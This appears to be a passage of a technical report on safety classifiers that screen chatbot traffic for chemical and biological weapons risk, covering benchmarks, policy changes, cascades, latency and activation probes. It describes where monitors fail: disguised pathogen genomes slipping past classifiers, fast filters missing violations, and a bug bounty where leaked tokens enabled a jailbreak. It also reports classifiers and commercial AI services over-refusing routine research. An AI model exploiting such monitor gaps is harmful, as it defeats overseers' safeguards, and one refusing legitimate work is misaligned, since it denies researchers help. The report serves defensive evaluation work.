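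BioTIER includes some toxins but doesn't otherwise cover chemistry. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) lists chemical topics among its planned additions.

### Both kinds on the same biology problems

The only direct comparison is small and comes from a company blog. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six safety classifiers on 73 problems from BioSecBench-Refusal. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark to test whether AI systems recognise and refuse risky research requests.

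LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes 40 of the problems as routine research. The other 33 contain a threat, often a concealed one, such as a disguised pathogen genome or an attempt to evade DNA order screening. LatchBio pasted each problem's data files, including raw genetic sequences, into the text. Each classifier judged every problem three times, and LatchBio used the majority verdict.

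gpt-oss-safeguard received a short biosecurity policy. Llama Guard 4 used the risk categories that Meta had trained it on, one of which covers biological weapons. The last row of the table shows how a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored.

| Classifier | Threats flagged, of 33 | Routine tasks flagged, of 40 | Correct, of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 22 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 11 | 37 |
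| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 |

gpt-oss-safeguard caught a quarter of the threats. Llama Guard 4 caught three times as many, but it also blocked more than half of the routine, legitimate research tasks, twice as many as gpt-oss-safeguard. The average of the share of threats caught and the share of routine tasks allowed is 60% for Llama Guard 4 and 48% for gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 50% for random guessing.

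The fixed classifier, Llama Guard 4, did better on this test but often chose the wrong category. Across all repeated trials, it applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to threats. It caught the real threats mainly under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. It might have missed many of them if they had been written as ordinary sentences.

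gpt-oss-safeguard did try to apply the policy. It mentioned the policy in 72–82% of trials and used the term "dual-use" in 68–81%. But in 84% of the trials with a threat, it argued its way to a harmless reading. In one case, a request presented a genetic construct as crop improvement. The trace accepted that description and declared the work legitimate without examining whether the construct matched it.

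This looks more like a lack of biological knowledge than a failure to follow rules. OpenAI gave the safeguard models no additional biological data during training, and even a specialist would find it hard to recognise a disguised genome from its raw sequence without software. Better policy wording probably wouldn't fix that, though it might fix some of the false alarms.

One of the false alarms concerned a gene drive for malaria control, a genetic change designed to spread through wild mosquitoes. gpt-oss-safeguard identified the defensive purpose but flagged the request because the policy allowed defensive work only if it provided no "meaningful uplift". LatchBio presents this as the model reasoning its way from the right answer to the wrong one. It can also be read as the model applying a badly worded exception literally, since a detailed engineering design clearly provides some uplift.

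LatchBio also noticed that the length of the reasoning trace predicted mistakes. On threats, the traces that led to the right verdict had a median of 343 words, compared with 141 for the wrong ones. On routine tasks, the wrong verdicts had the longer traces, at 321 words compared with 202. LatchBio suggests that hidden threats need more thought, while extra thought about routine work leads the model into error. A simpler explanation is that it may take more words to argue that something breaks a rule than to say it doesn't, since the longer traces in both cases were the ones that ended in a flag.

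Supplying a policy didn't help on its own. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, accepts a written policy but returns only a score, with no reasoning. It gave the threats an average score of 0.005 and the routine tasks 0.072, so on average it rated the harmless work as more dangerous. It scores a randomly chosen threat higher than a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time, and no choice of threshold can correct that.

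When given raw sequences, WildGuard, a fixed classifier with 7 billion parameters, sometimes stopped giving verdicts and instead repeated meaningless text or invented strings of DNA letters. One of LatchBio's figures looks wrong. LatchBio reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron got about 28% of the problems right, but also that it caught 9% of threats and allowed 88% of routine tasks, which works out to 52% correct overall.

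The comparison is too narrow to show which design is more accurate. It included only 33 threats, so a 95% confidence interval for gpt-oss-safeguard's recall runs from about 13% to 41%. The policy was only 55 words and had no examples. ROOST and OpenAI say 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) seems to work best, and they recommend several borderline examples. LatchBio doesn't specify which size of gpt-oss-safeguard it used or how much reasoning effort it allowed. It also tested only requests, so a check on the chatbot's answer might have caught some of the threats the classifiers missed.

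The problems were hard for commercial systems too. LatchBio reports that services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine requests more often than those with hidden risks. The low scores may therefore reflect how hard it is to find a hazard concealed in biological data. They don't indicate how either kind of classifier would handle a plainly worded request for help with a pathogen.

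No public test appears to have compared gpt-oss-safeguard, or any other classifier trained to reason from policies, with a fixed classifier on the same chemistry cases. Anthropic's 2025 study comes closest, but it compared its chemical-weapons classifiers only with prompted versions of Claude that had not been trained to apply policies.

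## What happens when the policy changes?

When a developer changes a hazard policy, the classifier's verdicts have to change with it. How much work that takes depends on the kind of classifier.

Suppose a company has allowed its chatbot to help fix any failed experiment and now wants to restrict that help for dangerous pathogens. The steps would be roughly these:

| Step | Policy-reasoning classifier | Fixed classifier |
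|---|---|---|
| Write the new rule | Edit the policy | Edit the labelling instructions or constitution |
| Prepare training data | Not needed | Relabel affected examples or generate new ones |
| Train | Not needed | Retrain and choose a new threshold |
| Test | Run labelled cases | Run labelled cases |
| Release | Replace the policy text | Replace the model |

If 600 of the company's 20,000 training examples involve failed experiments, a specialist who needs two minutes to relabel each one would spend 20 hours on them. Someone also has to find all 600. If 100 keep their old labels, the classifier will learn from examples that contradict the new rule. Generating new examples from a constitution saves much of the specialist's time, but the company still has to remove the old ones and retrain the classifier.

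OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reasoning classifier, lets it update policies in live products faster than it could retrain a classifier, but it doesn't publish a time for either. The claim is plausible because editing a policy skips two of the steps above, though the saving could be small if testing takes most of the time. Anthropic announced less restrictive biology safeguards about two months after it launched Fable 5, but that interval probably included studying the false alarms and deciding what to change, so it doesn't show how long retraining takes.

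Quick policy edits suit the way OpenAI releases models. It often starts with stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in practice. A company that expects to revise its rules several times in the weeks after a launch has more reason to avoid retraining its classifier than one whose rules rarely change.

In a cascade, the work required by a policy change depends on whether it alters the topics covered or only the rules within them. A fast classifier that only separates biology from everything else can stay as it is when the company changes its rule on failed experiments, because those questions still count as biology. If the company adds chemistry to its policy, the fast classifier has to learn to recognise chemistry too. Otherwise, the messages covered by the new rules will never reach the slower classifier that applies them.

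### Teaching a classifier to use the policy it receives

Editing the policy only helps if the classifier applies the new version. A model trained on thousands of examples that label questions about growing dangerous viruses as violations might keep flagging such questions under a policy that allows them. Ordinary tests can easily miss this problem because most content should get the same label under the old and new policies.

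*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method designed to prevent the problem that policy-reasoning classifiers face when a policy changes. The classifier, also called CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 2. It receives a written policy and a text and returns 0 or 1. It doesn't write a reasoning trace, so it isn't a policy-reasoning classifier in the full sense, but it faces the same problem.

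The Contradictory Example Training method pairs the same text with several policies that require different labels. For example, an insulting remark might violate a broad hate-speech policy but be allowed under one that prohibits only threats of violence. The model can't learn a single correct label for the remark because the label depends on the policy.

If a text violates a share p of the training policies, a model that ignores the policy can achieve at best this accuracy on that text:

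best accuracy without using the policy = max(p, 1 − p)

If a text is paired with five policies, two of which prohibit it, a model that ignores the policy can label the text correctly at most 60% of the time. If every training example came with the same policy, each text would have only one correct label, and the model could reach 100% without using the policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxic speech. They wrote four variants of each, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also changed individual definitions, such as which groups a hate-speech policy protects. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject.

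This approach needs policies clear enough that each text has one correct label. To find unclear wording, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model rewrite each policy without changing its meaning. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled the same texts under both versions, and people reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

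The process saves a lot of labour, but it can't catch a mistake that the tool makes under both wordings. That is a bigger concern in chemistry and biology than in hate speech. If the tool doesn't recognise a hazardous procedure, it will probably label the text "allowed" both times, so no specialist will review it.

### How well CoPE follows new policies

The tests used texts and policy variants that Chakrabarti and colleagues had held back from training. This table gives the F1 scores they report:

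| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal set | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech, ETHOS public set | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | not reported | not reported |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | not reported | 52% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, on every row. Its lead over the fixed classifiers is less certain. It beat Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on the internal hate-speech set but by only one point on ETHOS, which other researchers built. Fixed classifiers may do nearly as well when a policy is close to the definition they learned. CoPE also had an advantage on the internal sets because their labels came from the same team and process as its training data.

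The held-back policies were new versions of policies on familiar subjects. A model that has trained on very strict and very permissive rules about self-harm should be able to handle a rule in between. These results don't measure how well it would apply a policy on a subject it hasn't trained on, such as toxic chemicals. Chakrabarti and colleagues also avoided rules that require the classifier to infer an author's intentions or check whether a claim is true, and they tested only English.

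### DynaGuard and rules from outside safety

DynaGuard (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of unfamiliar rules. It is a family of classifiers trained on conversations paired with about 40,000 policies, most of them about how a company's chatbot should behave. The rules include "Do not give discounts" and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". DynaGuard can give a verdict with or without writing out its reasoning first.

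The DynaBench dataset also includes a handmade test set of 543 conversations, and none of its rules appears in the training policies. The classifier must decide whether the chatbot broke any rule in the policy. The median policy has ten rules and the longest has 91. Several people labelled a sample of 25 conversations and agreed on all of them, though the sample is small.

| Classifier | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks | F1 on DynaBench |
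|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B, without reasoning | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| GuardReasoner-8B, with reasoning | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B, without reasoning | 75.1% | 51.1% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |

GuardReasoner had the highest average on ordinary safety benchmarks but did badly on the new rules, and it did worse with reasoning than without. Learning to reason about familiar kinds of harm evidently didn't prepare it to reason about refunds and appointment times. Some of the low scores may also come from the prompt format. Llama Guard 3, for example, received the whole policy inside one extra category called "Policy Violations", which is an unusual way to use it.

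In a second experiment, Hoover and colleagues isolated the effect of the training data by training copies of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, on different material. The copy trained only on standard safety data had an F1 of 33.3% on DynaBench, up from 26.7% before training. The copy trained only on DynaBench's varied policies reached 75.4%. Its F1 on WildGuard's safety benchmark also rose from 41.0% to 68.0%, even though its training included no safety categories.

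Reasoning made little difference to how well the model followed new rules. A copy trained only on labels scored 75.9% on DynaBench, while a copy also trained to reason scored 75.4%. On WildGuard's benchmark, the reasoning copy scored 68.0% and the label-only copy 53.2%, but the reasoning copy had also received extra reinforcement learning, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap. Still, training on many different policies seems to do more to make a classifier adaptable than a reasoning trace does.

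DynaGuard-8B got 73.4% of cases wrong when the policy called for factual knowledge and 60.7% wrong when rules had several clauses. A hazard policy is likely to involve both. To apply a rule about Schedule 1 chemicals, for example, the classifier has to know which chemicals are on the schedule, and a rule about dual-use work usually has exceptions. Its error rate was much lower for long policies. These rates are rough because DynaBench divides its 543 conversations among 16 types of difficulty, an average of about 34 each.

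Two of those types resemble a change in safety policy. In "Ultra Safety" cases, the policy prohibits language that standard safety rules allow. In "Anti Safety" cases, it permits something a safety classifier might normally flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. Neither type is among the three with the highest or lowest error rates, so DynaGuard-8B's error rate on each was between 1.4% and 53.4%. A developer would want a much more precise figure before relying on such a classifier to permit work that its training treated as dangerous.

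### GSPR and the difference between "unsafe" and "breaks this rule"

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained a policy-reasoning classifier on 19 taxonomies, or lists of safety categories, that together contain 167 policies. Each training prompt contained a selection of categories from one taxonomy, so the list kept changing. The classifier had to decide whether a text was unsafe and, if so, which category it violated. It received this reward:

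reward = format score × (α₁ × safety score + α₂ × category score), where α₁ + α₂ = 1

The safety score is 1 if the safe-or-unsafe verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and the category score works the same way. If the two weights are equal, a well-formatted answer that flags an unsafe text under the wrong rule earns half the reward. This scoring therefore rewards the classifier for learning which rule applies, not just whether the text seems harmful.

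Li and colleagues then tested it on four datasets whose taxonomies had not appeared in training:

| Classifier | Safe-or-unsafe accuracy | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSPR, built on Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8% | 6.0% |

Llama Guard 3 judged safety almost as accurately as GSPR but rarely named the right category. Li and colleagues found that it could answer only in its own fixed format, so its 6.0% score on categories partly reflects mismatched labels. Even so, the result shows that a classifier can score well on safety under a new policy without using that policy. Most of the harmful texts in these datasets would presumably be harmful under any reasonable set of rules.

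HEx-PHI, one of the four datasets, is an extreme case. Its published accuracy and F1 figures are consistent with every item being unsafe, in which case a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On this dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right about safety 96.5% of the time but chose the right category only 51.0% of the time. Testing whether a classifier can adapt to a new policy requires texts that one policy prohibits and another allows.

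gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did worse on average than Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no special training as a classifier. The prompt may be part of the reason. One of the four datasets appears to be the 2022 moderation set on which OpenAI reported an F1 of 82.9% for the same classifier. Li and colleagues report 76.6%, and they used their own prompt instead of OpenAI's internal policies.

GSPR's gain over the model it came from was small, but another comparison supports training on varied policies. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to train a version of RSafe with the same list of policies in every prompt. It chose the right category 25.2% of the time on the new taxonomies. When they varied the policies but kept the same rewards, accuracy rose to 74.1%. Adding the category reward and some worked examples of reasoning raised it to about 80%.

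CoPE, DynaGuard and GSPR used different data and training methods, but all three studies found that models handle new policies much better after training on many different ones. None of the studies reports a score for chemical or biological rules. The closest subject is drug sales, which Chakrabarti and colleagues included in their tests but left out of their results tables. OpenAI says that reasoning helps gpt-oss-safeguard apply newly written policies, but it hasn't disclosed how varied its training policies were.

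### One question, two groups of users

Trusted access creates a practical need for two policies at once. The earlier sample policy restricts actionable help with growing a dangerous virus, whatever the user's purpose. A second version for vetted scientists could allow that help for approved research and leave the ban on weaponisation unchanged. Three requests would then have these labels:

| Request | Public policy | Policy for vetted scientists |
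|---|---|---|
| "Why do virus cultures sometimes fail?" (general answer) | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Our culture of a dangerous respiratory virus keeps dying. What should we change?" | Restricted | Allowed |
| "How can we order its DNA without the supplier's checks?" | Prohibited | Prohibited |

With a policy-reasoning classifier, the developer's software would look up the user's account and send the matching policy with the request. The software has to choose the policy based on the account record, not on what the user claims.

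A fixed classifier with a single score would work poorly here. If it scores the request for help avoiding the supplier's checks lower than the question about the failing culture, any threshold that lets the question be answered also lets that help through.

A fixed classifier could still manage both groups if it gave separate scores for weaponisation and dual-use help. The software would block either kind for the public and only weaponisation for vetted scientists. The developer would need to retrain the classifier only if a category's definition changed. This weakens trusted access on its own as an argument for policy-reasoning classifiers. They become more useful if the rules differ in detail between many institutions, for example if one may work with a certain family of viruses and another may not.

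### How GPT-Rosalind's safeguards differ

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-sciences research, is a real example of different safeguards for different users. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI limited access to organisations that do legitimate life-sciences research, work to improve human health and have strong security controls. In September, OpenAI ended the preview and made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

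For these users, OpenAI changed the model's training and monitoring as well as the policy. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help with biological weapons. OpenAI also chose not to use the kind of automated monitors that block answers in real time on its widely available flagship models.

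The main safeguard is vetting. OpenAI checks that an applicant has a credible scientific use and proper research oversight, and can control who uses the model. Approved organisations must limit access to staff who need it. OpenAI then monitors for misuse with automated classifiers, account-level signals and, in some cases, specialist review. It can also withdraw access.

When a classifier checks answers after they are sent, a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary review, but the scientist still gets an answer. However, a correct alarm may come after a dangerous answer has reached the user. That seems a reasonable trade for a small group of known organisations, but it depends on good vetting and on nobody stealing an approved account.

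OpenAI looks for weapons work and for use that is "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose". A question about growing a virus could be routine for a vaccine laboratory and odd for a company that analyses crop genomes. A classifier or human reviewer can't judge this from the text alone and also needs the customer's approved purpose. OpenAI could include that purpose in the policy it gives a policy-reasoning classifier, but it doesn't specify which kind of classifier it uses.

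OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October, again has sections on trust-based access and on biological and chemical safeguards. The June card describes OpenAI's decision not to block answers in real time, which may not apply to the newer model.

### Testing an edit before release

A developer can rewrite a rule in minutes, but the new wording might also change verdicts on questions the developer didn't mean to affect. A regression test checks for this by running the classifier on cases with known answers before and after the change. In chemistry and biology, experts usually have to supply those answers.

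Suppose a developer edits a policy to let vetted scientists get help with failing virus cultures, then runs the classifier on 1,000 test cases under both the old and new versions. The edit should change 50 verdicts. Instead, 60 change, 45 correctly and 15 by mistake, and another five that should have changed don't.

Experts need to label the cases near the edited rule in advance, whether or not the verdict changes. Reviewing only the 60 changed verdicts would take less of their time, much as Chakrabarti and colleagues reviewed only the texts on which two sets of labels differed. But it would reveal only the 15 mistakes among them and miss the other five, where the classifier kept following the old rule.

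A useful test set for a hazard policy would include:

- cases whose label should change, with experts' new labels
- similar cases just outside the edited rule, whose label should stay the same
- clear and disguised weaponisation requests, which every version must prohibit
- ordinary chemistry and biology questions from students, technicians and researchers
- cases to which several rules apply, in case the edit changes which one takes priority
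- requests and answers that earlier versions misjudged

Each test case should come in more than one wording, and a policy-reasoning classifier should judge it several times because its verdict can vary between runs. If the company has separate policies for different users, it should run the cases under each one. The developer should also hide some cases from whoever edits the policy. Otherwise, the editor may keep adjusting the policy's wording until it fits those cases.

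The number of weaponisation cases limits how much a clean result can establish. If a classifier misses a share m of such requests, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent cases is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

If a classifier's true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n. After 100 cases without a miss, the true rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases. The calculation applies only to requests like those in the test. If two specialists each spent two minutes per case, reviewing 300 cases would take 20 hours of work in total, far longer than editing the policy.

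Experts can reuse most of their test labels when a policy changes. A request for help releasing a toxic chemical should keep the same label under nearly every future policy, so after the first round they mainly have to relabel cases close to each edit. A fixed classifier needs the same tests after retraining, and probably broader ones, because retraining adjusts the model's weights and can change how it classifies requests on unrelated subjects. No public test set of this kind appears to exist for chemistry or biology, and publishing a complete one would give attackers a list of requests to practise on.

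If a serious gap appears in a live product, waiting for a full test could be worse than releasing an imperfect rule. The developer could run the weaponisation cases and a small set of ordinary questions, release a stricter rule, and finish the remaining tests afterwards. Loosening a rule is usually less urgent, so the developer has less excuse for skipping the full set of tests. If an edit goes wrong, the developer of a policy-reasoning classifier can quickly restore the previous text, and a company with a fixed classifier can do the same with its old model if it keeps that model ready.

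## How much time and computing do they take?

A policy-reasoning classifier saves work when the policy changes, but it takes more time and computing on every message it judges. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard "can be time and compute-intensive", which makes it hard to run on all the content on a large platform. Most practical designs are therefore meant to use written reasoning on as few messages as possible, or to get its benefits without writing the reasoning out.

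### Where the delay comes from

A language model can process all the tokens in a policy and a message at the same time, but it has to write its reasoning trace one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A rough estimate of the delay is:

delay = reading time + (tokens written × time per token)

Suppose reading the input takes 0.1 seconds and writing each token takes 0.02 seconds. A classifier that writes a 300-token reasoning trace and a 20-token verdict takes 6.5 seconds. A fixed classifier of the same size that returns a score without writing any tokens takes 0.1 seconds.

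A long policy increases the computing more than the delay. With a 600-token policy, a 100-token message and 320 tokens of output, the policy-reasoning classifier processes 1,020 tokens, about ten times as many as a fixed classifier that receives only the message. Since the policy is the same each time, the software can store the results of processing it and reuse them, which cuts the ratio to about four.

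Checking the chatbot's answers can make users wait longer. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier scores an answer token by token, so the user can read the text as the chatbot writes it. A policy-reasoning classifier normally judges a finished text. If the chatbot takes 20 seconds to write an answer and the classifier takes 6.5 seconds to judge it, the user waits 26.5 seconds for the first words instead of seeing them almost at once. The classifier could review each paragraph as it appears, but it would have to write a new reasoning trace each time. OpenAI does something similar for image generation and its video model Sora 2, where Safety Reasoner checks the output in steps and can block it in real time.

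### Measured response times

*LPG*, published in May 2026, reports some of the most useful timings. They are averages over two benchmarks in which classifiers apply a supplied list of rules. A single Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory processed the items one at a time.

| Classifier | Written reasoning before the verdict | Time per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | No | 232 ms | 70.2% |
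| Qwen3-4B | No | 238 ms | 69.3% |
| LPG-4B | No, but some internal steps | 748 ms | 84.5% |
| DynaGuard-8B | No | 1,296 ms | 76.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Yes | 3,765 ms | 59.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Yes | 4,021 ms | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes | 8,383 ms | 71.1% |

The two Qwen3-4B rows give the clearest estimate of how much time written reasoning adds, because the models are the same size. Reasoning took 35 times as long and raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it helped much more with finding violations, raising F1 from 49.4% to 64.6%.

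Reading the policy seems to account for little of the delay. On the DynaBench half of the test, where policies average nearly 14 rules, DynaGuard-4B took only 242 ms to read everything and answer. DynaGuard-8B took 5.6 times as long, though it has only twice the parameters, possibly because it wrote more than just a verdict.

At these speeds, a service with a million messages a day would need 97 GPUs running continuously to check them all with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but fewer than three with the version that answers immediately. Real services process many messages together on each GPU, so they would need fewer in both cases. A small company with 1,000 messages a day could review them all with written reasoning in under two and a half hours on one GPU, and may not need a more elaborate system.

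The table doesn't include a fixed classifier, but one the same size as Qwen3-4B should be at least as fast, because it also answers after one reading and has no policy to read. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't include response times, which would vary with the reasoning effort the developer sets. The benchmarks also don't cover chemistry or biology, where reasoning traces may be longer. In LatchBio's biology test, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote a median of 343 words when it correctly flagged a threat, which is about 450 tokens, or 9 seconds at the speed assumed earlier.

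### A fast classifier in front of a slow one

OpenAI limits Safety Reasoner's use of time and computing mainly through the cascade described earlier, in which the model reviews only the content that a fast classifier sends to it. For biology, OpenAI builds the first stage from small models like those behind its public Moderation API.

OpenAI runs several topical classifiers side by side for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and sends content to the reasoning model if any classifier flags it.

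To see how much a cascade can save, suppose a service handles a million messages. A fast check costs 1 unit and a slow review costs 100. The fast classifier escalates 3% of the messages, or 30,000:

cascade: 1,000,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 100 = 4,000,000 units

slow review of everything: 1,000,000 × 100 = 100,000,000 units

The cascade costs 4% as much. In general:

relative cost = (cost of fast check ÷ cost of slow review) + share escalated

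In this example, most of the remaining computing goes to the escalated messages. Halving the share escalated would reduce the total from 4% to 2.5%, while a fast check that used no computing would reduce it only to 3%.

The formula also fits a real system. In one of Anthropic's cascades, the fast classifier uses about a third as much compute as the slow one and escalates about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the cascade uses 43% of the compute needed to run the slow classifier on all traffic, and the fast classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 77%. In this cascade, reducing the fast classifier's compute would help far more than reducing escalations.

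How much computing a cascade saves depends heavily on who uses the service. OpenAI's fast classifier selects content by topic, which works well when few people ask about biology. On a service for biologists, it might escalate 60% of messages, and the cascade would use 61% as much computing as reviewing everything. Anthropic's fast classifiers look for suspicious exchanges instead, so they can let routine biology through. This is harder, because it is easier to recognise that a message concerns a virus than that it is dangerous.

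The delay is also uneven. With the times measured for the two Qwen models, 97% of messages would take 0.24 seconds and the other 3% would take 8.6 seconds. The average would be about half a second, but with a filter that selects messages by topic, the same chemists and biologists would have most of the long waits.

Even with a cascade, reasoning can use a lot of computing. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else (16 ÷ 84), close to the 23.7% that Anthropic estimated for its fixed 2025 classifiers. Fixed classifiers can therefore use a lot of computing too, particularly if a fairly large one reads every message. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI doesn't define "total compute" and 16% is the highest figure it saw. OpenAI also says it often uses relatively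 large amounts of computing when it first releases a model, so the share may fall later.

### What the fast classifier misses

A cascade loses some recall because the slow classifier never receives the violations that the fast one misses:

recall of the cascade = share of violations escalated × share of those that the slow classifier catches

Suppose 100 of the million messages violate the hazard policy and the slow classifier catches 90% of the violations it receives. The operator can set the fast classifier's threshold to escalate more or fewer messages. With invented but plausible numbers, the choices might be:

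| Messages escalated | Violations escalated, of 100 | Violations caught, on average | Cost relative to slow review of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 76.5 | 2% |
| 3% | 95 | 85.5 | 4% |
| 10% | 99 | 89.1 | 11% |
| All, with no fast classifier | 100 | 90 | 100% |

Raising the share of content reviewed from 3% to 10% nearly triples the computing required and catches about four more violations. The extra computing would not be worthwhile for spam, but it could easily be for chemical and biological weapons. Reviewing everything would catch only one more violation on average and take nine times as much computing again.

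The slow classifier reviews only what the fast one escalates, so it can't catch violations the fast one misses. If the fast classifier escalates 85% of violations, the two together can catch at most 85%. For ChatGPT agent, multiplying OpenAI's recall figures for the two stages gives a combined recall of about 80%, although the company measured the two figures on different material.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the whole system on a deliberately difficult set. Recall on biology was 94.8% overall, 87.7% for the check on prompts and 89.7% for the check on the model's output. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, two checks with independent mistakes would have caught about 98.7%. The checks therefore probably tend to miss the same cases, perhaps because the same fast classifiers fail to escalate them.

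Operators can't easily find these misses in live traffic. At the 3% setting, five violations remain among the 970,000 messages that the fast classifier lets through. Sending a random 10,000 of those messages for slow review would increase the cascade's computing by a quarter and find, on average, 0.05 violations. To measure the fast classifier's recall, the developer needs a set of known violations, including some that barely mention chemistry or biology.

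### Blocking and asynchronous review

A developer also has to decide whether the user waits for the slow review. With blocking review, the system withholds the answer until the classifier finishes. With asynchronous review, the system sends the answer while the classifier is still running, and intervenes if the verdict is "not allowed". OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously to keep its products responsive.

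The drawback is that the user may already have read something dangerous. If the review starts when the chatbot starts writing, then:

tokens exposed = review time × writing speed

If a model writes 50 tokens per second, the user sees about 420 tokens, or roughly 300 words, during a review that takes 8.4 seconds. A short answer could be complete by then. In Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty, a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer was enough to produce what looked like a universal jailbreak. A review would have to finish in about 2.6 seconds to expose no more than 128 tokens at that speed. If the classifier has to judge the answer as well as the question, it starts later and the user sees more.

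How much this matters depends on what an attacker needs. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it is more worried about persistent probing than about a single answer getting past one layer. It expects someone trying to make a weapon to need tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals or an account ban would get in the way. If so, an asynchronous review that catches the third question is still useful. The argument is weaker for an expert who needs only one missing detail.

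Blocking review is easier to justify for the small share of messages that a cascade escalates, and asynchronous review is easier to justify for the rest. An operator can also review conversations after they end and use the results to investigate accounts, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind's vetted customers.

### Reading the chatbot's internal signals

Activation classifiers are much cheaper than ordinary ones because they reuse work that the chatbot has already done. As the chatbot processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. The simplest activation classifier, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

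score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter chatbot needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

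Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is harder than the formula suggests. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training labels every token of the dangerous answer "harmful", so the probe learns to score the shared opening at about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position in the answer a weight proportional to:

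exp(score before σ ÷ τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. Positions where the probe sees no harm hardly count, so it can rate the opening as safe without a penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training, which stops a single odd token from triggering a flag. Using both techniques worked better than using either alone.

They then built a cascade. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines the two, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The constitution covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table compares this cascade with earlier designs, including an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the chatbot's answer together with the user's message.

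| Design | Computing, relative to the 2025 design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe version used about one-fortieth as much computing as the single-exchange classifier, and testers found serious jailbreaks less often. If the 2025 design added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot, this one would add less than 1%, although the chatbots and classifiers have changed since the 24% estimate.

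Only part of the saving comes from using two stages. When Cunningham and colleagues moved from the single exchange classifier to the cascade without a probe, computing fell by a factor of 5.4. Their updated larger classifier accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the rest. The probe's contribution is clearer. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic and needed almost no computing itself, so the earlier formula predicts about one-eighth the computing of the cascade without a probe (43.3% ÷ 5.5%). The researchers measured roughly that reduction.

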